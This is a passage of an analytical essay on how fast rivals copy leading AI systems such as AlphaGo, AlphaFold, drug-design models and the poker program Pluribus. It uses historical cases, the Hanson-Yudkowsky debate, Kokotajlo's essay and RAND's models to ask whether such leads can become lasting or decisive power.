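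How early a rival learns of a project can matter more than how fast it works. Suppose a product takes three years to develop. By the ratios above, a copy takes 70% as long, or about 25 months, so a rival that starts on launch day will finish 25 months behind. A rival that hears about the project 12 to 18 months after it begins, and starts at once, will finish only one to seven months after the launch.

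Most of the AI followers started after the leader's announcement, and they still had serious copies within seven months. That is fast by Mansfield's standard, partly because his figures include building a plant, starting production and preparing to sell the product, which aren't necessary for a program. Full parity took longer, but not unusually long. DeepMind had worked on AlphaFold for about four years before its 2020 result. If OpenFold's developers started when DeepMind published the method, they matched it in about 16 months, a third of the time. They could also check their work against AlphaFold 2's weights, a kind of help that chemical companies don't give their rivals.

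Patents slowed imitation less than people tend to assume. Competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products in the sample within four years. The firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of copying by 11%. The figure was about 30% for prescription drugs, because a chemist can quickly work out what a pill contains. For two of the unpatented products, a patent would have made copying cheaper, since the firm would have had to disclose information it could keep secret. Isomorphic's silence about IsoDDE likewise withholds information that a patent would disclose.

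### Why advanced weapons are harder to copy

Military technology seems to show the opposite. Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the most advanced weapons have become so complex that a rising state no longer saves time and money by using the leader's research. Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that rising states have this "advantage of backwardness". Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought. A century later, China was struggling to match American stealth fighters despite better communications, a globalised economy and cyber espionage.

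Such a weapon is hard to copy because every part has to work almost perfectly. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) gives the example of a jet engine with a 0.1% chance of failure, which is too high for a fighter that has only one engine. The two scholars considered China to be behind in engines, aerospace software and stealth. Much of the missing knowledge is tacit, and in War on the Rocks they quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." Their evidence stops in 2019, and China has continued to develop its fighters since then.

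AI systems are easier to copy than fighter aircraft in two ways. Benchmarks usually measure average performance, so a program with a few weak spots can still score almost as well as the leader, while an aircraft with one weak part may crash. A trained network also contains the results of its makers' unwritten skill. Someone who steals the drawings of an engine still has to learn how to cast the turbine blades, but stolen weights work as well for the thief as for the owner if the thief has suitable chips and the code to run them.

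The comparison with fighter jets fits better where followers have to train a system themselves. Trade-offs between kinds of molecule made AlphaFold 3 hard to train, and Gilli and Gilli describe similar problems in aircraft. The comparison also fits the most advanced AI chips, which few companies know how to make.

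## How long a lead must last to become power

A lead lasts long enough to become power if the leader can use it to gain something that lasts after rivals match the capability, such as land, an exclusive contract or victory in a war. The time this takes is the conversion time. It varies by use, so a program's lead of five months or two years can be ample for one purpose and far too short for another.

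### A simple model

Let L be the length of the lead and C the conversion time, both in months from the day the leader has a working system. The lead brings a lasting benefit if L is greater than C. It can also bring one if what the leader gains during L lets it build a longer lead next time.

Suppose a mining company builds a program that finds copper deposits from old survey maps. The company starts work on two sites a month, and each takes 12 months to test and buy. Once a rival has an equally good program, the two bid against each other and the landowners get most of the gain. If rivals need 18 months to match the program, the company can complete purchases for six months before the bidding starts, which gets it about a dozen sites cheaply. It still owns those sites after rivals catch up. If rivals need only nine months, the bidding starts before the company can complete any purchases,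 so it gets no sites cheaply.

Halving the lead would therefore leave the company with no sites, and doubling it from 18 months to 36 would quadruple the number of sites to 48. The useful time is L − C, which can change by a much larger proportion than L.

A lead shorter than C can still be worth having. A trading firm that earns an extra $1 million a month for ten months keeps the $10 million. But from the eleventh month, that cash is its only advantage, unless it has spent the money on staying ahead.

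A lead can also last if the money it earns pays for the next one. Suppose a software company earns an extra $10 million for each month that its program is the best, and spends it all on research for the next version. A six-month lead then brings in $60 million. That buys a 7.5-month lead for the next version if each month of lead costs $8 million, but only 4.8 months if each costs $12.5 million.

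| Version | Lead in months, at $8 million a month | Lead in months, at $12.5 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 14.6 | 2.5 |

Each month of lead produces 1.25 months of future lead in one case and 0.8 in the other, shown in the right-hand column. Whatever its initial length, a lead grows if this number is above 1 and gradually shrinks if it is below 1. If each new version arrives just as the old one loses its lead, the company in the right-hand column, which starts with a six-month lead, stays ahead for 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months in all. That would be long enough for a two-year conversion if the work could continue from one version to the next.

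### Why a constant lag can mean a growing gap

The capability gap depends on the speed of progress as well as on the lag:

capability gap = rate of progress × lag

The rate here is the leader's average rate of improvement over the lag. Suppose the leader improves by 10 points in the first year, 20 in the second and 40 in the third, and a follower always reaches each level six months later. The gap is 5 points at the end of the first year, 10 at the end of the second and 20 at the end of the third.

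A wider gap can also shorten the conversion time. If the mining company's program is right about half its sites, the company has to drill a lot before it dares to buy, but it could skip much of that drilling if the program were right about nine in ten. A six-month lead that was once too short might then be long enough. So a lag in months, such as those measured for chess engines or open-weight models, can't by itself show that a lead is harmless.

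### Bostrom's historical lags

In his chapter on decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom examines past technology races, including those for nuclear bombs and satellites, to find a typical lead. In Katja Grace's summary, the leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite in October 1957, and the United States followed less than four months later. The United States tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union on 29 August 1949, a lag of 49 months.

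Bostrom argues that leads of this length could be decisive if AI improved fast enough. If an AI took a week to go from human level to far beyond it, a project a few months behind would still be below human level when the leader finished. If the same improvement took decades, several projects would be partway through it at once. Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how progress accelerates. A follower that starts only slightly later may still be far weaker when the leader finishes, for the same reason that the gap grew from 5 points to 20 in the example above.

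The bomb is the most discussed of these cases, because the American lead was long and the technology obviously powerful. One participant in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, an online discussion, thinks the United States probably had a decisive advantage and could have stopped the Soviet Union from getting the bomb, but didn't press that advantage. The discussion also mentions that the mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the American military, supported a preventive war. But the United States had few bombs for much of its four-year lead, each far weaker than the later hydrogen bombs, and the Soviet Union had a huge army in Europe.

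The conversion time C was longer than 49 months if the sceptics are right, and shorter if von Neumann was. We can't tell which from history, because the United States didn't try to turn its lead into lasting power. Measuring conversion times from other past cases is difficult for the same reason, since a leader that gained no lasting power may have lacked the time, the means or the wish to do so.

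### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

The economist Robin Hanson has long argued that no single AI project will get far ahead of the rest of the world. His main opponent has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their exchanges on whether one AI could improve so quickly that it outran everyone else, which they called "foom". It opens with Hanson's imagined company, UberTool, which improves its own tools in private and then suddenly takes over whole industries.

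Hanson accepts that a small, secretive team can make a big leap in a single product. In *How Different AGI Software*, a blog post about an earlier Go program, he argues that a firm can do well from one secret innovation, but a nation's economy depends on so many that no single one matters much, and a nation that stopped sharing with others would mostly hurt itself. An AI that could do nearly every mental job would need a range of skills more like a nation's, so Hanson expects many teams to build it with shared tools and none to be far in front. A Go program is more like a product, so DeepMind's leap didn't surprise him.

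Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this view. DeepMind had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge in building it, yet the program was stronger than its predecessor and simpler, with one neural network instead of two. On Yudkowsky's reading of Hanson, a single laboratory shouldn't be able to pull far ahead, because adapting AI to any task should require components from all over the market. DeepMind had needed few of those. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's special chips, a concentration of expertise at DeepMind, or both.

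Yudkowsky also stressed the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that DeepMind was losing interest in the contest. They had done so without any AI improving itself, the main mechanism he had relied on in the debate. He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go suits self-play unusually well.

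Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple tool that was superhuman at certain tasks, and that computer science already had many, such as methods for sorting lists. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and doubted that finding one more would let its owner outdo the world. He agreed that neither side could easily prove its case. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* records what might change his mind, including examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

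The later history of Go supports each of them on a different point. Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could replace a large body of specialised knowledge, and not only in Go. Kokotajlo later commented under Yudkowsky's post that much of it also applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, language models that beat more specialised programs by using a standard design and a lot of computing power. But neither barrier Yudkowsky named held for long, since Facebook and then KataGo's developer reached superhuman play without Google's chips or DeepMind's staff.

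DeepMind's system needed only one network and one training loop. That simplicity let DeepMind leap ahead without a market full of suppliers, but it also let a volunteer publish working code within days. Hanson's conclusion that leads don't last held in Go, though his argument about complexity doesn't explain why. Because DeepMind had published its method, we also can't tell from this case how long a simple but secret design would have stayed ahead.

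### Kokotajlo's case for short leads

In a 2019 essay, Kokotajlo accepted much of Hanson's picture and asked whether a single project could still gain a decisive advantage. He started from Paul Christiano's forecast that the arrival of advanced AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but happen 10 to 100 times as fast. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage at 30% or more, whereas people who expect such gradual, widely shared progress often conclude that nobody could.

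He first estimated how long a lead a country would have needed to dominate the world at historical rates of progress. He argued that if countries had Elo ratings for war, then several times in the past 300 years the strongest country would have rated at least 400 points above the whole world of 30 years earlier, and so would have won about 90% of the time. Much of his evidence is naval. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and later designs made those steamships obsolete in turn. By this reasoning, a 30-year lead was enough for domination. The equivalent lead is three years if progress runs 10 times as fast, and less than four months if it runs 100 times as fast.

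Kokotajlo then argued that a project could stay that far ahead without out-researching everyone else combined. He imagined projects that each choose whether to publish their ideas or keep them secret. Every project can use the published ideas, so the one with the most secret ideas always has the most to work with, even if the others make more discoveries in total.

Secrets get out through spies, leaks and sales, but Kokotajlo didn't expect these to speed up as much as research would. Spies are still people who have to work their way into an organisation. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American bomb project and still tested its first bomb four years after the United States did. A project also wouldn't have to sell its inventions quickly, since DeepMind had gone years without a profit while its parent company funded it. Britain had tried and failed to keep its inventions at home during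 the Industrial Revolution, but Kokotajlo thought secrets were much harder to keep in a whole economy than in one company.

In the scenario that follows, the leading project starts a year ahead, but its lead shrinks to six months. Kokotajlo equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At the speeds he assumed, however, they would equal only 5 to 50 years. They would reach his 30-year mark only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast as it did during the Industrial Revolution.

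### The objections and the mistake

Christiano objected that hoarding inventions is expensive. Most companies pay to use other people's private inventions, and they raise the money by selling their own. A project that sold nothing would have less to spend on computing and on others' inventions, so companies that traded would soon overtake it. He also thought that progress depends more on computing power, energy and data than on brilliant people talking to one another, so secret ideas would be a smaller part of any lead. Kokotajlo answered that investors can support a project for several years, and that a government could fund one from taxes on the whole booming economy.

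Another reader pointed out that a company could sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. That answers part of Christiano's objection, because the leader could then earn money and keep its secrets. A second reader noted that having one company 30 years ahead does not put a whole country 30 years ahead. A third recalled the age of battleships, when a new design gave its inventor little lasting advantage because every country with good shipyards switched to it and the race began again. The capacity to build was scarce in that case, and it takes longer to copy than a design.

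Kokotajlo later found a different mistake in his own argument. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time, and he thought none of the critics had noticed.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a follower gains 30 useful ideas a year and the leader has 90 secret ones. The follower needs three years to catch up. If domination requires a 30-year lead, the leader would need 900 secret ideas. If progress then runs ten times as fast, the follower gains 300 ideas a year and the required lead falls to three years, as Kokotajlo had said. But a three-year lead still takes 900 ideas, and the leader's 90 now put it less than four months ahead. Faster progress has shortened the required lead and the actual lead by the same factor.

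To keep its three-year lead, the project would have to enlarge its hoard tenfold while progress accelerated. The lead would at least hold steady if every project discovered all its own ideas and kept them secret. Kokotajlo compares this case to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind.

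In practice, projects also rely on public research. If the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the rest from public sources, its rivals get that 90% too. The leader's hoard of private ideas then grows only slightly, and its lead in time shrinks almost as fast as progress speeds up. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead under these conditions would be nearly as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

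He recommended leaving the essay out of a collection of the year's best posts. He still thought a decisive advantage could arise from gradual progress, but the argument now suggested that this was less likely the more widely research was spread. He guessed that a corporation doing 30% of the important research at the start might still gain one. He also still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research, which would help a leader, but was unsure whether that would offset the shrinking lead.

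The correction removes a reason to think that short leads become decisive simply because progress is fast. As noted earlier, a follower that stays the same number of months behind while progress accelerates still falls further behind in capability. But for the lag to stay the same, the leader must discover and hide more and more.

### Horowitz on military uses of narrow AI

Kokotajlo's argument concerns AI that speeds up research in general. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018) examined narrow AI, meaning systems limited to one kind of task, such as AlphaGo. He compared narrow AI with electricity and the combustion engine because each has many uses and none is itself a weapon. He asked how quickly a military advantage from narrow AI would spread.

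Horowitz's answer depends on whether the useful systems also have civilian uses. If they do, companies around the world have a reason to build them, and armed forces can adapt the results. Railways spread this way in the nineteenth century. They let armies move faster than ever, but merchants wanted them too, so many countries built dense networks and none kept an advantage for long. Much AI research was also public, and running a trained program takes far less computing power than training it. Horowitz expected that early leads would be hard to keep under these conditions, and that armed forces with systems of similar quality might compete by having more of them.

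Leads would last longer if the most important military systems had no civilian counterpart. Horowitz's example is software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed. A rival couldn't adapt it from a commercial product and would have to steal it or work out its principles by watching it. Military programs also need protection from hacking and deception that civilian ones may lack. High training costs would slow copying whether or not there was a civilian counterpart, because only the richest countries and companies could afford to copy. Horowitz didn't predict whether the most important systems would have civilian counterparts. Hacking, at least, has fit the case where they do, since open-weight models in 2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones.

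Horowitz argues that how armed forces use a technology matters as much as who has it. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used the planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, saw that a carrier could serve as a floating airfield and strike on its own. In 1940 France, Britain and Germany all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had worked out how to use them together.

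These cases complicate the simple model, in which the leader's chance ends when a rival matches its technology, because the rival often needs time to convert the technology into power too. Suppose a navy leads by 12 months but needs 60 to reorganise around the new weapon, while a less tradition-bound rival needs 36. The rival will be ready in month 48, a year before the inventor. With equal conversion times, the inventor would have finished a year ahead. The carrier's inventor lost its advantage because it converted slowly, and faster copying by its rivals would have made little difference.

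### What makes a lead grow or shrink in RAND's model

In the software company's case, the outcome depended on whether a month of lead gained the company more or less than another month of lead. RAND built a much fuller model of the same question for two rival economies with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it assumes can do any job a person can. The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, AI use, and computing hardware.

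These gaps shrink as followers imitate the technology, the leader runs out of new places to use it, and other countries build their own data centres. But the gaps also widen one another. Better AI is worth using more widely, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations describe the contest:

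change in x per year = a·x + β·z

change in z per year = ρ·x + b·z

Here x is the gap in quality and z the gap in use, both on logarithmic scales. The numbers a and b measure how each gap changes by itself. They are normally negative, and a value of −0.14 means that a gap would halve in about five years. The number β is how much the leader learns from wider use, and ρ is how much better AI increases use. The gaps grow if a + b is above zero, or if

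β × ρ > a × b

In one of RAND's illustrations, a and b are −0.2, so each gap alone would halve in about three and a half years, and β and ρ are 0.9. The product of β and ρ is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 product of a and b, so the feedback outweighs diffusion and the lead grows even though rivals copy quickly. In another illustration, a and b are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. There, the product of β and ρ is 0.005, less than the 0.0625 product of a and b, so diffusion outweighs the feedback and the follower catches up.

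RAND calls this first mechanism a flywheel. The second is a positive feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The third is a shortage of chips or electricity, which limits the leader at first but ends up protecting it if its extra income lets it build capacity faster than the follower. Slow investment delays these effects but doesn't necessarily reverse them.

RAND then ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values and head starts of 3 to 24 months. The table shows how often the gap tended to close and how often the leader became 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, depending on how quickly investment responded to differences in productivity.

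| Head start | Gaps close, fast investment | 100-fold gap, fast investment | Gaps close, slow investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

In the remaining runs, the gaps grew slowly. On average, the leader was about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common but hardly changed how often the gaps closed.

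That last result largely follows from the form of the equations. Doubling every initial gap doubles every later gap, so a longer head start affects the size of the lead more than whether it grows or shrinks. RAND acknowledges that followers might catch up faster when they are further behind, which would keep some of these gaps from growing without limit. A real economy may also have thresholds like the mining company's, where a few extra months determine the outcome.

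The percentages are not forecasts either, because most of the divergence comes from RAND's choice of which values to try. RAND drew the parameter *a* evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so AI sped up its own improvement in about 62% of the runs, and in the model such self-improvement always makes the gaps grow. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. The hardware mechanism accounted for 80 of the other 82. The flywheel alone accounted for two, because wider use soon ran into hardware shortages.

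The cause of the divergence also affects how late a follower can respond. RAND tested a strong package of restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and growth, starting once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. The package prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the cases without self-improving AI, but in fewer than 12% of those with it.

These figures don't carry over to narrow systems, because a Go or protein program can't replace human labour in general, but the mechanisms can. AlphaZero learned from self-play, so more users would have taught it little, and DeepMind sold nothing that might have funded a longer lead in chess. Isomorphic is better placed to extend its lead, because its results attract investors and drug companies, which bring money for computing and sometimes private data. Its lead will grow only if those resources improve IsoDDE faster than rivals can catch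 up, and OpenDDE took five months to come close on antibodies.

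## Whether copying is the reason superiority did not become power

The diffusion explanation is that superhuman narrow systems gave nobody a decisive edge because rivals matched them too soon. Rivals did match the best programs in Go, chess and protein structure prediction, and none of those programs gave its owner lasting power. But copying may not be why, since DeepMind would have had only a very good chess program even if nobody had copied AlphaZero.

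### The explanation as an argument

The diffusion explanation needs four premises:

1. For some time, one group alone had a system much better than anyone else's.
2. That superiority was worth a lot outside the task itself.
3. Rivals matched the system before its owner had turned the superiority into something lasting.
4. If rivals had not matched it, the owner would have gained a decisive edge.

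If any of these premises is false in a given case, copying isn't what kept that owner from power. Whether the last premise is true depends largely on what "decisive" means. Bostrom's standard is control of the world, and hardly anyone would expect a protein program to give its owner that, so by that standard the premise is false in almost every case. The explanation is more likely to be right if a decisive edge can also mean lasting control of one industry.

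There is good evidence that the leading systems had no close rivals for a time. No other program played nearly as well as AlphaGo in March 2016, and AlphaFold 2 gave the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets in the protein-structure contest it entered. Chess is a weaker example, because AlphaZero was about 52 Elo points ahead of a program that was already superhuman.

Evidence about lags is relevant to only half of the third premise. It shows when rivals caught up, but not whether the owner was using its lead to gain anything at the time. The last premise is even harder to test because it concerns what would have happened without copying. The best evidence for it would come from valuable systems that rivals failed to match.

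### What DeepMind gained while it was alone

The period before the first copy is a natural experiment, because copying can't yet have taken anything from the leader. If copying is the main obstacle to power, the leader should gain power during that period and stop gaining it once a rival has a copy. The leader should gain little even while it is alone if the main obstacle is something else.

In Go, no rival matched DeepMind for about two years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, unless one of the proprietary programs caught up sooner. DeepMind won $1 million from the match and gave it to charity. It also gained experience that it used in chess and shogi, and fame, which presumably helped it recruit researchers. It didn't build a business on Go, and it had already moved on by the time Facebook's program beat professionals in 2018, so the copy didn't interrupt anything DeepMind was doing with Go.

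DeepMind was the only group with AlphaFold 2's accuracy for seven and a half months. During that time it wrote its paper, made the program faster and prepared a database of predicted structures. Alphabet may also have planned its drug business, Isomorphic Labs, in those months, since it founded the company in 2021. But most of the rewards came after DeepMind had given the program away. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper received half of the 2024 chemistry Nobel for predicting protein structures. Isomorphic announced its first funding round, of $600 million, in March 2025, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. OpenFold had matched AlphaFold 2 about two years earlier.

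AlphaFold 3 is a similar case. Its lead on small molecules lasted about four months, until Chai-1 came out in September 2024. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* reports that Novartis doubled the number of projects in its partnership with Isomorphic the following February, when Boltz-1 was also available. Isomorphic may have had better private models by then, so Novartis may have been paying for something it couldn't download. Still, the free copies didn't visibly hurt Isomorphic's business.

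A serious objection to treating these periods as experiments is that the prospect of copying could prevent gains before any copy exists. A company that expects rivals within a year has no reason to start a project that needs ten years of exclusivity. DeepMind may have published AlphaFold 2 partly for this reason. The objection is weaker for things DeepMind could have done quickly but didn't, such as selling Go analysis to professionals or protein predictions to drug companies.

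### Low stakes in board games

Skill at a board game confers little power because the result binds nobody outside the game. A laboratory that can beat every Go player can't make any of them play, and it gains nothing from those who decline. The highest price anyone suggested a leading grandmaster would pay for sole use of AlphaZero was a seven-figure sum. By contrast, Dubach reports that Eli Lilly paid Isomorphic $45 million just on signing their agreement.

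AlphaGo Zero's self-play method was more useful than the program itself because other people could apply it to other problems. DeepMind published the method, so it gave up its biggest advantage before anyone had finished copying the program.

Low stakes are therefore enough to explain why superiority at Go and chess did not confer power, even if no rival had copied the systems. This weakens the diffusion explanation considerably, because much of the clearest evidence that rivals catch up fast comes from these two games, where a longer lead would have changed least.

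### Trials that take longer than the lead

In drug design the stakes are high, and the best competing explanation is that everything after the computer's work is slow. A new drug normally has to pass three phases of human trials before a regulator will consider it. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures, taken from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

| Phase | Main question | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
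|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The three phases together take somewhere between two and seven years, without counting the laboratory work before them, any gaps between them, or the FDA's review. The chance that a drug passes all three is roughly

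0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 0.064

or about one in sixteen.

A program that predicts how molecules bind can help with only part of this. If it became so good at avoiding side effects that every drug passed phase 1, the chance of passing all three phases would rise from one in sixteen to one in eleven. Most drugs would still fail, many of them because they don't help patients. A molecule can bind perfectly to its target protein and still not help if that protein isn't important to the disease.

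Early results fit this picture. Dubach cites an analysis in which 80% to 90% of drugs discovered with AI passed phase 1, compared with a historical 40% to 65%. Only about 40% passed phase 2, about the same as other drugs. Dubach calculates that if both patterns last, 9% to 18% of drugs that enter trials would succeed, up from 5% to 10%. The phase 1 advantage is uncertain because the FDA's figure for all drugs is 70%. Few AI-discovered drugs had finished phase 2. Better binding predictions might also improve phase 2 results eventually, but nobody has shown this yet.

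As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest was zasocitinib, which was due for an FDA decision in early 2027. Whether it counts is debatable, because its discoverer, Nimbus, relied on physics simulations as well as machine learning. AIAIAI.FYI also lists failures, one in phase 1 and another in an early part of phase 2.

Isomorphic Labs hasn't reached this stage. In November 2026, five years after its founding, Isomorphic reported positive results from tests before human trials, "setting the stage for clinical entry". If its first drug enters trials in 2027 and passes every phase, it could reach patients between about 2030 and 2035.

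A wait of that length appears to support the diffusion explanation perfectly, because leads lasted from four months to a little over two years, and rivals would match the program long before the leader sold any drugs. On this view, slow trials are part of the copying explanation, since they lengthen the conversion time enough for copying to end the lead before the conversion is complete.

But a drug company doesn't have to stay ahead until its drug is approved, only until it has designed good molecules and filed the patents, which may take just a year or two. It can patent a molecule before trials begin, and the patent lasts 20 years from filing. A rival that builds an equally good program a year later can't sell that molecule, though it can look for a different one that acts on the same protein. Dubach guessed in 2026 that Isomorphic's lead over the open programs would last 18 to 24 months.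 After five months, OpenDDE came close to Isomorphic's program on antibodies but not on small molecules.

Suppose a company patents 32 promising molecules while its drug-design program is ahead of its rivals'. At a success rate of one in sixteen, two become drugs and the other 30 fail in trials. A lead five times as long might produce ten drugs, enough to make the company large and profitable, but it would still share the industry with many others. Slow, unreliable trials therefore limit what a company can gain from a lead in drug design, even if nobody ever copies its program. Copying probably matters too, because it forces the leader to compete for further patents.

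### The AlphaFold database

An owner can also end its own advantage by giving away its system's results. DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of predicted protein structures, and a year later they expanded it to more than 200 million structures, covering nearly every protein whose sequence was in the public catalogues. Companies and universities could use the structures equally freely.

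DeepMind gave away more by releasing its database of predicted structures than by releasing the code, because a biologist who wanted the shape of a known protein no longer needed to run AlphaFold 2, let alone copy it. DeepMind could instead have sold the structures one at a time, or kept those that looked useful for drugs. It would then have had a head start on every protein until others repeated the work.

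It is hard to say how much DeepMind gave up by releasing AlphaFold 2 for free. RoseTTAFold was already free and nearly as accurate, so a paid service would have had a free competitor from its first day. To that extent, copying reduced what DeepMind gave up. But Mohammed AlQuraishi's account suggests that DeepMind had planned to release the program before it knew of the copy. In that case, DeepMind would have ended its own lead even without being copied, out of generosity or a wish for scientific credit.

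DeepMind's later behaviour suggests that owners give away systems they don't expect to sell. DeepMind had no drug business to protect when it announced AlphaFold 2. By 2024 Alphabet had one, and AlphaFold 3 was released without code and with a ban on commercial use. DeepMind's decision to give AlphaFold 2 away therefore explains what happened to that system, but it is a poor guide to systems whose owners want to profit from them.

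### When more skill wins nothing more

In some tasks, a player who is already good enough gains little by improving. AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 of their thousand games. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, even a perfect program couldn't beat a careful enough opponent.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game such as poker, where one side's winnings are the other's losses and the players take turns in the better seat, someone who follows an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose at random, with each option equally likely. Someone who plays this way will break even on average against any opponent, including the best player in the world.

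Poker is far more complicated, but the same principle applies. Once a follower's program is close to equilibrium, a better program can win almost nothing from it. This limit makes a lead less valuable and makes catching up permanent, because the leader has no room left to improve.

The guarantee doesn't hold with more than two players, but the margins over the best people can still be small. The professional Linus Loeliger, whom many consider the world's best at six-player poker, played 5,000 hands of it against five copies of Pluribus, a program built by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University. Facebook AI (2019) reports that he lost 0.5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of 1.0, a loss too small to distinguish from luck. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.) Two other champions lost at rates of 2.5 and 4.0, so Pluribus was probably better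 than people at this level, but a superhuman player's income depends mostly on finding weaker opponents.

### Poker after Pluribus

Poker is a useful test because people play it for money and the makers of Pluribus tried to keep others from getting the program. In the main experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of players who had each won more than $1 million. It won about 5 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands. If each chip had been worth a dollar, it would have won about $1,000 an hour.

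Pluribus was also unusually cheap to train and run. Facebook AI trained its basic strategy in eight days on one 64-core server, which would have cost less than $150 to rent, and it played on two ordinary processors. A rival with the code could therefore have afforded to run many copies. Scientific American's *Humans Fold* reports that the team published pseudocode for other researchers but withheld the program because superhuman players could badly disrupt online poker. Facebook itself had no plans to exploit the program.

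Withholding the code did not keep strong programs out of online poker, because other people had been building them for years. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024) reports that Russian students wrote a program that beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in the world computer poker contests of 2012 and 2013. The students' program was good enough to win money from the people who played online, though beating the university programs did not make it superhuman, since top players still beat those programs easily at the time.

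At first the students and a few friends ran the program themselves, day and night. Then they let partners run it for a share of the winnings, and in the end they sold it to anyone who wanted it. If they could have taken over the game by keeping the program private, they would have had no reason to sell it. Selling made sense because one group could play at only so many tables, and the poker sites were learning to detect and ban its accounts.

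Publicly available programs kept improving after 2019. In 2022, a program from GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training, beat Slumbot, the winner of the last annual computer poker contest, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual winning rate for a strong professional at around 5, but the two figures can't be compared directly because the opponents differ. The match was also two-player, whereas Pluribus's achievement was in six-player poker. Even so, a company was selling training based on a superhuman program about three years after Facebook and Carnegie Mellon had tried to limit the spread of such programs.

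By 2026 people no longer needed a specialised poker program to play well. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave general language models a library of advice from expert players and code that selects the advice relevant to each decision. With this help, GPT-5.5 lost to GTO Wizard's program by 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands, compared with 13.2 without it. Slumbot lost to the same program by more, although this doesn't prove that GPT-5.5 would beat Slumbot. The code is public and the method involves no training, so anyone copying it needs only access to a good language model.

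The effect on online poker is harder to establish. Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel describes sites full of bots and large numbers of players leaving, and Morgan Stanley analysts called the bots an existential problem for the game. Yet some private poker clubs invite bots because customers won't join an empty table, and the Russian group now sells bots to poker sites for this purpose. Chellel puts the sites' revenue at about $3 billion a year, so the business has survived.

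British figures are inconclusive. The Gambling Commission's *Statistics and research release* shows that active online poker accounts fell by 11%, from 210,417 in June 2024 to 187,600 in June 2025. But accounts in the category that includes online casino games fell by 14%, and bots can't explain that, because casino customers mostly play against the house. Miller's *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban* (2026) reports that the poker site GGPoker banned all outside software from 1 December 2026, including displays of opponents' statistics. But the ban was a response to a hacking scandal, as PokerNews' *Online Poker Players on GGPoker Can No Longer Use a HUD* (2026) explains, and not to superhuman play.

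Copying spread the winnings in poker among more people, but it isn't clear that it prevented anyone from gaining power. A player who always wins soon runs out of opponents, and the sites can close the account at any time. Even the owner of the only superhuman program would have depended on the money that weaker players were willing to lose and on websites that other companies controlled.

The research behind Pluribus also had possible military uses, with much higher stakes than poker. Tuomas Sandholm, one of its two creators, founded Strategy Robot, a company with an exclusive licence to apply his laboratory's techniques to defence and intelligence. The U.S. Army's *Army game-theory research better allocates military resources, fight cancer* called the work extremely relevant to military problems in which nobody knows what the other side will do.

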